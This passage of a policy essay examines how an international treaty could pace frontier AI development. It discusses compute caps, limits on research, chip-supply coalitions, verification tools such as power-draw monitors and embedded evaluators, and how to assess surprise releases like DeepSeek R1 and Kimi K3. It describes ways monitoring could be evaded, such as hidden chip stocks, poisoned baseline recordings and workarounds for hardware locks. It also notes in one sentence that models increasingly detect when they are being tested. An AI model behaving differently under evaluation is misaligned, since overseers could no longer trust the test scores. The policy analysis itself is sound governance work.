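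Anthropic released similar figures on 4 December, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

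President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP was well above what any developer was known to have used in 2023. Three years later, McCandlish warned that the same threshold would miss some capable models, and said the Hugging Face incident fell outside rules that relied on it. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The parties could write a falling cap into the treaty instead of a fixed one. To hold capability constant while efficiency rises sixfold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 within 2.6 years. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 FLOP in a week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A cap on its own, fixed or falling, would therefore work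 for only a few years.

### Limits on capability and deployment

A capability limit avoids this problem in principle, because it applies regardless of how a developer made the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would cover more efficient methods as well as larger training runs, because both lower loss.

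A limit on pretraining would miss most of what happens in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. DeepSeek's R1 was also a surprise of this kind, since the company made it by applying reinforcement learning to a model it had released a month earlier. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

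Rivals would also have to agree on the text used to measure loss. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. If OpenAI shared the code, another developer could train on it and get a misleadingly low score, which would distort any comparison of the parties' positions based on those scores.

Tests of what finished models can do would catch gains from reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their limits on capability, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, its developer already has it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving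 rapidly*, 2026).

Test scores may work better as a reason to review a cap than as the limit itself. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a meeting of experts, but not if it releases a party from its obligations.

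Deployment limits would have kept R1 and Kimi K3 out of the news, at least for a while, and the public reaction is a large part of the danger. But developers could keep building models. Anthropic's figures showed three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly more capable than its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a treaty limited only deployment, private leads like this could grow until a leak revealed them all at once. The strongest reason for a deployment limit is that it would stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, which nobody can take back.

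### The MIRI draft's thresholds and research bans

Scher and colleagues combine a compute cap with limits on research. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they set these thresholds for the parties:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
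- Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to supervise. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

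The research limits are meant to stop better methods from undermining the cap. Slowing yearly improvement from sixfold to twofold would make the cap last 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

Scher and colleagues admit that new methods could still make the agreement less effective. They worry most about sudden jumps that come without warning and about approaches to AI that need far fewer chips. They saw early signs of trouble in OpenAI's reasoning models, which get better results by computing for longer when they answer. In 2025 they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

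### How the draft would revise its limits

The technical body would test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see what developers could now achieve at that scale. If delay would be dangerous, its director-general could immediately change a threshold or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) approved it unanimously. When a change is less urgent, the technical body could update the thresholds itself, but either country could veto the update. The parties would also hold a review conference every three years.

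Speed is the best feature of this procedure. A conference every three years would be far too slow on its own, because at the rate of sixfold a year, efficiency would rise 216-fold between meetings.

The veto is its weakness. If a Chinese developer lawfully found a method seven times as efficient as the old one, and the director-general cut the cap to a seventh, China could let the cut expire after 30 days and keep its advantage. The United States would then have to accept the gap or leave, which is the choice a revision procedure is supposed to prevent.

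An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have had a 15-member council vote on such changes within about a day, with a simple majority enough to keep them. That prevents one country from blocking a cut, but the United States and China would probably not let other countries outvote them on something so important. A compromise would be to keep the veto but reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stays in force until both countries agree to lift it. Each would then risk being stuck with a cut it disliked, but neither could gain by delaying.

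### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The most practical objection is that governments could not enforce such restrictions. Large projects need many staff and chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might develop a quite different approach to AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while perhaps tens of millions of people know the basics. Governments could keep track of the researchers at those companies, but not of everyone who knows the basics.

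Advances in AI have made enforcement harder. The draft lets data centres keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building better ones. A year later Amodei warned that AI was doing enough of this work to speed up progress sharply. A country could now use its permitted models for banned research, leaving inspectors few human researchers to interview. Checking how people use existing models would be much more intrusive than checking for new training runs.

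The draft would also hold back science. It would forbid parties to fund, teach or publish banned research, but a better training method often helps medicine or physics as much as general-purpose AI, and more efficient chips would save electricity everywhere. In the United States, such rules might also conflict with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the government had that power.

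The most serious objection to a ban as a response to surprises may be that it turns discoveries into violations, which gives developers good reason to hide them. Under the MIRI draft, even an unfamiliar method in a training run would be evidence of illegal research. The draft provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but researchers would be more likely to use it if the treaty also promised them immunity and perhaps a reward.

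A less drastic option is to limit how much of their computing companies devote to improving AI. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. This limit would also restrict the thousands of small experiments that a cap on each model would miss.

The parties would still have to define the restricted work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but say that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect rule. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That assumption is risky if a breakthrough can come from a small experiment. It is safer if Davidson's point about scale holds widely, because developers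 would then need large experiments to find out which ideas work.

Limiting the computing used for research looks easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, and does less harm to science. It would probably slow efficiency gains less than a successful ban would, so the parties would have to revise the cap more often.

### Whether a coalition that controls chips can contain outsiders

MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country, provided its members control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print their circuits, and three companies dominate memory. A coalition of the United States, China and their close partners could refuse to sell chips to anyone else and supervise any that outsiders rented from it. The chips outsiders already owned would gradually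 wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and those that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and eventually sabotage.

This is probably right about new chips, but a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP makes existing ones more important. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to do 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, about 1,300 could do 10^25 in three months, and about 13,000 could do 10^26, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. At 2025 prices, 1,300 H100s would cost about $40 million and 13,000 about $400 million, although a developer would need more for experiments. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The coalition therefore needs to include every country with a large stock of chips from the start, even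 those that do little AI research.

MIRI concedes that an outsider's better methods could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a country with few chips many years. Suppose an outsider can train with 10^25 FLOP and wants a model that now takes 10^26. If its efficiency grows by 50% a year because it works alone, it needs 5.7 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it needs 1.3 years. MIRI's "many years" is plausible if research has slowed inside the coalition and its results no longer leak out. Containing outsiders therefore depends on research limits that are hard to enforce.

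Copying is a quicker way to catch up. Developers have already published the weights of many powerful models, and an outsider can download them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop this. They limit further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP, but that rule binds only parties to the agreement, and 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks. Since reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, an outsider might improve a downloaded model considerably. The largest models would at least be awkward to use in secret. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, even compressed to four bits each.

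Copying alone cannot take an outsider past the models it copies. In Gan's model, a follower that learns mainly from the leader slows down as it catches up. If the parties stop improving their models, an outsider that copies those models will catch up and then have to rely on its own research. Its arrival at the frontier would make the news but would be a weak reason to abandon the agreement. To prevent even that, the parties could stop publishing weights before they negotiate the rest of the treaty, and limit outsiders' access to their best models to make distillation harder.

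The argument fails if the outsider is China, which is developing its own chip industry, already has a large stock of chips and has developers close to the frontier. MIRI therefore makes China's membership essential. The second step of Amodei's plan leaves China outside, so the Americans would rely on export controls and their lead in compute to contain it.

MIRI's last resort against a determined outsider is force, including military strikes on data centres. That threat is hard to believe against a country with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally. The parties could agree in advance on a milder response. If independent tests showed that an outsider's models had surpassed theirs, both would be allowed to raise their caps by the same amount, under joint supervision, until they caught up. This would give up some restraint, but neither party would have to leave the agreement to keep pace with a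 third country.

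## Watching rivals' progress so that less comes as a surprise

An agreement is more likely to survive a rival's advance if the other parties expect it. They then have time to understand the advance and revise their limits before anyone panics. DeepSeek's R1 caused a panic even though the company had published much of the evidence beforehand.

### What DeepSeek had published before R1

DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023. Its V2 model of May 2024 was so cheap to run that larger Chinese companies cut their prices. On 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, DeepSeek let the public try a preview of R1 and reported scores similar to the OpenAI model's on mathematics tests.

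DeepSeek then released V3, the model on which it built R1, on 26 December with a detailed technical report. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months for about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It also wrote that it had used an R1 model to improve V3's reasoning. When investors sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January, the cost figure had been public for a month and the preview for two months.

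DeepSeek released the preview without weights or a paper, so outsiders had to wait until January to learn how the company had trained it. But people were surprised mainly because they had not been paying attention. Amodei wrote two days after the sell-off that V3 was the real innovation and that Anthropic had noticed it in December, though most investors and politicians apparently had not.

The parties to an agreement could cheaply avoid some surprises by having a small technical staff read rivals' papers, test their models and brief officials every month. Others would remain. Kimi K3 came about six months before Amodei expected a model like it, even though he had good reason to follow Chinese developers closely. The staff might also have fewer papers to read, because DeepSeek published by choice and developers bound by an agreement might stop publishing.

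### What each method could detect

Some monitoring methods give earlier warning than others, and only some could reveal a gain in efficiency, the kind of surprise that can still happen under a compute cap.

| Method | What it observes | How soon | Maturity in late 2026 | Would it reveal an efficiency gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | How much computing a party has, and where | Months before a model exists | Better checks about a year away | No |
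| Data centre inspection | Undeclared chips and buildings | Weeks or months | Common in other treaties, new to AI | No |
| Checks on chip use | Whether chips are training models or running them | Seconds to weeks | Prototypes | Only with a review of the code |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and experiments | Often before release | Early and voluntary | Yes, in companies that admit them |
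| Research transparency | Methods and results | On publication | Partial and voluntary | Yes, except in secret projects |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Unpredictable | Usable now | Sometimes |
| National intelligence | Construction, purchases, communications | Unpredictable | In use | Sometimes |
| Testing of released models | What finished models can do | Days to months after release | In use | Yes, if the training compute is known |

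### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Chip counts can give the earliest warning because a developer needs hardware before it can train anything. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. American export authorities, exporters or accredited auditors would carry them out. An agreement with China could use similar checks, but China is very unlikely to accept American export officials as inspectors.

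The number of chips a party has limits what it could train with known methods, but it is a poor predictor of who will make a surprise breakthrough. DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips. Many companies had at least that number, so counting chips could not have singled out DeepSeek.

Inspectors also need to find undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the evidence for detecting a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis. Nobody knows how small a site could be before it escaped notice, and researchers have barely studied detection when the owner tries to hide the site.

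Treaties already provide for on-site inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. No government has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), perhaps because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. Routine visits, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, avoid this problem because nobody has to voice a suspicion first.

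Neither counts nor visits would reveal a new method when it is discovered. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer usually has to test a promising method at a larger scale, where inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

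### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest check on chip use is a log of every job the chips do. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep one and publish the shares of its computing that go to research, customers and other uses. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 20% to improve its models could be using 26%.

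Reports on how companies allocate their compute matter even for rules that don't mention compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model internally. A company could evade it by running the model on unmonitored chips.

Rivals with little trust in each other would want evidence that a data centre's operator cannot edit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between machines in the data centre. The operator commits to the records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. Inspectors then pick some at random and check them on computers with no outside connection. Checking only a sample keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records were false, checking 300 random records would expose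 at least one false record about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Measuring a chip's power use is a separate way to check what it is running. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip. A program trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes in which Kimpson had hidden training by alternating it with permitted work, and the median detection delay was three seconds.

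Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals before acting on them. A worse problem is that an operator who secretly trains a model during the first recording can make the monitor treat training as normal. The monitor may then miss later training, so inspectors would have to supervise the first recording closely.

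Much of the work on verification aims to confirm that chips are only running approved models (inference), not training new ones. That suits a complete pause, but a compute cap allows some training, so inspectors would also have to measure the size of each training run, which is probably harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into the easier problem.

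Inspectors who measured computing use perfectly would still miss a better training method. Scher suggests that they also review the code for training runs on monitored chips, perhaps using an AI system that reports only whether the method is new. A country could still make a discovery in secret, but it could not exploit that discovery in its largest data centres without the reviewers noticing. This depends on the reviewing system being hard to fool, which nobody can yet guarantee.

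### Evaluators, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Embedded evaluators are probably the best source of early warning about a lawful discovery. With the access Amodei proposes, they could see a better method working months before the public saw a model that used it. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

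Evaluators could tell the other parties that a developer now needed, say, a quarter of the compute to reach a certain test score, without revealing how its method worked. The parties could then start revising the cap before the model came out. However, evaluators can report only on companies that admit them, and Anthropic's promise to do so does not give them access to Chinese laboratories.

Whistleblowers can report on places that evaluators are not allowed to enter. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists legal protection for whistleblowers among its verification mechanisms and says companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the American financial regulator does. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret state programme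 would need more than money, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to the engineer's family.

When a developer makes a discovery without breaking any rule, a whistleblower has no violation to report. The parties could change that by requiring developers to confidentially disclose any large gain in efficiency, so that hiding one would be a violation.

Intelligence agencies can keep watching even when the other side stops cooperating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules about chips. The methods that need permission could become unavailable in a crisis, when the parties would want them most. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring foreign compute and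 collect more information on foreign AI development. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with each other's remote monitoring, and an AI agreement could copy that clause.

Intelligence can also be badly wrong. The CIA was still predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953 after the Soviet Union had tested one. AI research would be harder to follow than a nuclear programme, since it needs fewer people and much less equipment.

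Testing released models is the most mature of these methods, but it comes late. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its tests of DeepSeek's R1 and later models in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, which could speed up its testing.

Tests are more informative when inspectors have verified how much compute a developer used. Suppose a new model matches one that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and chip records confirm that its developer used only 10^25. The developer has probably become about four times as efficient, although it may have copied another company's outputs. Without the chip records, a large hidden training run would explain the result just as well. Scher adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so scores can be grounds for an investigation but are not enough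 to decide its outcome.

### What American and Chinese researchers think is feasible

Researchers from both countries examined these options together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification. It also examines how to turn broad aims into claims that someone could check. For example, "we develop AI responsibly" is too vague to check, but it could be replaced with "no training run at this site exceeded 10^25 FLOP in March".

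Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, these rely respectively on people such as auditors, on technical evidence that a claim is true, and on the chips and data centres themselves. They regard the approaches as complementary, which makes sense because each has different weaknesses. For example, a sensor can keep working when no auditor is present, but it might accept a false record that an auditor would notice.

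The paper cautiously concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. It also calls for research on tools that both sides can trust. This need is practical as well as diplomatic, because each government would suspect that a sensor built by the other was a spying device. The paper is not an official statement by either government, but it gives the official dialogue a shared starting point.

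An agreement signed today would lack most of these tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause would currently mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. The cost of a shutdown would give every party a reason to leave at the first surprise, so the tools could help an agreement last as well as start.

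*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from the nuclear experience that governments should build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. IFP similarly recommends that American officials use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre at home.

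### Plan A and the case for open research

The most detailed monitoring regime so far is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Its recommended course, Plan A, has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two countries would take three steps:

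- They take joint control of the supply of new chips, by licensing customers and placing auditors in the factories.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, and expect to find 98.5% of them.
- They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing with monitoring equipment that would take one to two years to develop.

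The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. A country with the equivalent of a million H100s could be hiding 15,000 of them, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in under three months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the hidden chips would take ln(1/0.015)/ln(6) ≈ 2.3 years to match what the country's whole stock could do on the day of signing. If it rose by only 50% a year, they would take about ten years. The hidden project might not overtake the monitored ones, which would also be advancing, but it could become dangerous well within a decade.

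Plan A would reduce lawful surprises by making all AI research public. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from little data. Companies and non-profit groups around the world notice quickly, and while the results are still preliminary, governments start arguing about whether to allow the technique. If DeepSeek had worked under such a rule, outsiders could have followed R1's training as it happened.

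Openness would also help uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about. Thousands of outside researchers reading a company's experiments might notice something important that an evaluator's list of questions missed. If every developer had the same methods, no company could build up a secret lead that would alarm the others if it leaked.

Publishing everything would have very serious drawbacks, however. American companies would have to give away some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead in methods. Worse, any hidden project could use each new discovery. If someone found a way to build a dangerous model with a few hundred chips, publishing the method would let people whom no treaty could monitor build one too. Plan A is meant to limit this danger by getting most of its progress from additional computing instead of better methods, but a regime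 that publishes everything has few ways to stop a new idea from spreading.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, also notes that its governments disagree about continual learning but have no procedure for settling the dispute short of destroying each other's data centres. Early notice helps little if the parties have not agreed on who decides how to respond.

A compromise would be to publish results and efficiency figures but show the methods only to inspectors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a related case for sharing industry-wide technical figures, which leading companies in both countries probably know already. The compromise would reveal less than Plan A and still give early warning of most lawful advances, though inspectors could leak the methods.

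### How transparency can prevent an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that the monitoring needed to show a country is complying may also reveal information that helps a rival attack or overtake it. They find evidence of this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

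The argument can be put as a simple condition. Let A be the least a rival must see to feel assured, and S the most a country can reveal and still feel secure. An agreement is possible only if

A ≤ S

If A is greater than S, both countries may want restraint but be unable to agree on inspections. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President Vance, asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Better monitoring could ease that doubt, but only if Beijing could accept such close monitoring.

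AI sharpens the conflict between monitoring and security. A rival with a list of all large data centres knows how much computing a country has, and also where to send missiles or saboteurs. An inspector who examines a training run may learn how to repeat it. Checks on civilian work may expose military work done on the same chips.

The privacy-preserving methods from computer science that Lawfare describes may partly solve this problem. A country runs agreed code on its own secret data and shows its rival only the result. The rival can confirm that the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. This raises S, because a country can prove more while revealing less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes combining such computations with special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

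These methods can show what a declared chip did, but they cannot rule out undeclared chips. To look for those, the parties still need inspectors and intelligence agencies, whose work is the most likely to expose military secrets. A could also be lower than officials assume, since in Gan's model monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would probably miss one.

Shared research helps a rival catch up even if everyone complies, and better cryptography cannot solve this problem. If the leader publishes everything, the rival soon matches it, and any secret advance would then put the rival ahead. Plan A accepts this and has dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. To keep the peace, it relies partly on each side's ability to destroy the other's AI computing capacity.

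An American government would probably find it hard to accept sharing the methods behind its efficiency gains, unless it agreed with Parrack that the country's real advantage lies in its stock of chips. China might welcome such sharing because it would have more to gain. Reporting only how much efficiency has risen seems better for the leading country if it is worried about surprises. It would learn most of what it needs to know about its rival and give up much less of its lead.

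### Whether to lock chips or only watch them

An agreement could go beyond monitoring and build its limits into the hardware. For example, chips could be designed so that they cannot be used for large training runs or for models that are not on an approved list. A party that got around these limits could gain a larger lead than it would under monitoring, even though preventing violations seems safer than watching for them after they start.

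Suppose the other parties notice a violation after D months. The cheat needs U months to free its own chips for training, and the other parties need V months to get theirs working on new models. The cheat's head start is then

D + V − U

Under an agreement that only monitors, a party that cheats can begin at once. If the others take one month to notice and another to restart, the cheater gets a two-month head start. Locks can shorten that lead. If they take everyone six months to remove and inspectors notice tampering within a month, both sides lose the same six months and the head start falls to one month.

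A cheat that has prepared a way around its locks in advance, however, can begin at once, while the others take a month to notice and six more to free their chips. Its head start is then seven months, about as long as the American lead that Finke estimates. These figures are only illustrative, but a government that designed or made the chips might well have such a workaround. Scher describes earlier digital locks, the restrictions on copying films and music, as the closest precedent for limiting chips to approved models, and notes that they have worked poorly.

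Locks on chips would not prevent surprise breakthroughs that comply with an agreement, since counting a chip's operations does not measure how well a developer uses them. Chips already in use would also need new equipment, and undeclared chips might never get it. Locks are more useful against companies and thieves than against a state that can take hardware apart.

Monitoring therefore seems the safer foundation for an agreement between governments, as long as the parties keep the staff and chips they would need to restart quickly. If they do add locks, each party should be able to open its own without the others' permission, but doing so should immediately alert the others.

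## Judging a surprise in its first weeks

Even good monitoring will miss some advances. The parties then have to work out what happened while legislators and the press demand an answer. They need to confirm what the new model can do and estimate how much compute it took. They can then judge whether the apparent advance is the result of cheating, a lawful discovery, an outsider's progress or hype, and consult the rival before choosing a response.

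| Step | Who could do it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the capability | Government testing institutes and private evaluators | A week for first results, a month for a full report |
| Estimate the compute | The agreement's technical body, or intelligence agencies if it has no records | Days with audited records, weeks without |
| Decide which kind of surprise it is | A joint panel of technical experts | About a week more |
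| Consult the rival | A standing commission of diplomats and engineers | First questions on day one, answers within 30 days |
| Choose a response | Heads of government | By about day 45 |

The testing times match how long evaluators took to test Chinese models in 2026. The other times are judgements, because no government has tried such a procedure. The steps can overlap. The first questions should go to the rival immediately, because even an innocent developer will need time to collect its records.

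### Confirming what the model can do

Opinions of Kimi K3 changed a good deal in its first week, and headlines made stronger claims for the model than its developer did, though the developer had the most to gain from exaggeration. Moonshot AI's launch statement, *Kimi K3* (16 July 2026), conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone, relying mainly on rankings from one evaluator, Arena. That same day, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, behind the two models Moonshot had named. By 20 July, analysts were talking about a gap of weeks, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

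The first government results came on 23 July, when Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

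These results were preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on one set of tasks. They had also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. But seven days was enough to show that a model could lead in building web pages while lagging well behind in hacking.

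A full evaluation takes longer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on a private software test, whose questions the model could not have seen in training, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. The report is dated 22 days after GLM-5.2's release but quotes a share valuation from nine days after that date, so it is safer to plan for a month.

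CAISI was late to test R1, and it found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It has since become much faster, testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model was released. Private evaluators can help, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay the group's measurements or force it to skip a model.

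An effective agreement might require the parties to stop publishing weights, so testers could no longer download them. Each party would then need a right to test the others' models on neutral machines. Otherwise, the first step would depend on whatever access the developer chose to give.

### What people misread about R1

Most misunderstandings about R1 came from comparing unlike things. The blogger thezvi recalls in *On Kimi K3* that people compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. A treaty official who made the same error could mistake an ordinary efficiency gain for a revolutionary one.

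Timing also made DeepSeek look more advanced than it was. It released R1 as soon as the model was usable, just before several American releases, and it showed users the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden. thezvi estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind at the time, though it had matched some features sooner, and writes that within two weeks it was clear American developers were still ahead. Later measurements are broadly consistent with this estimate. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as the leading models of late 2024.

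### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things:

- The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four months to 14.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
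- For K3, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's scale. thezvi guessed six months and thought it was at least four.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the difference in performance had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record.
- The most recent estimate, from late November, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

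The 3% figure is compatible with a gap of several months. When leading models all score above 90% on a test, a large difference in ability may move the score by only a few points. The choice of tests matters just as much. On Artificial Analysis's index, which heavily weights coding and office tasks, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Moonshot's own 35 tests included little serious mathematics and nothing on hacking or biology, and K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test.

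scaling01 also separates two questions that people tend to confuse. Looking back, one can ask when American models were as good as K3 is now, which gives the gap of about five months. Looking forward, one can ask how long China will need to match the best American model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the answer was 6.6 to 12.5 months after the announcement.

A government deciding whether to leave an agreement needs the forward-looking figure, the time it would take to catch up, because that determines the response window. This figure is less certain than the gap because it depends on guesses about future chips and methods. The two can differ a lot. In Gan's baseline case, the gap is six months but catching up takes 12.

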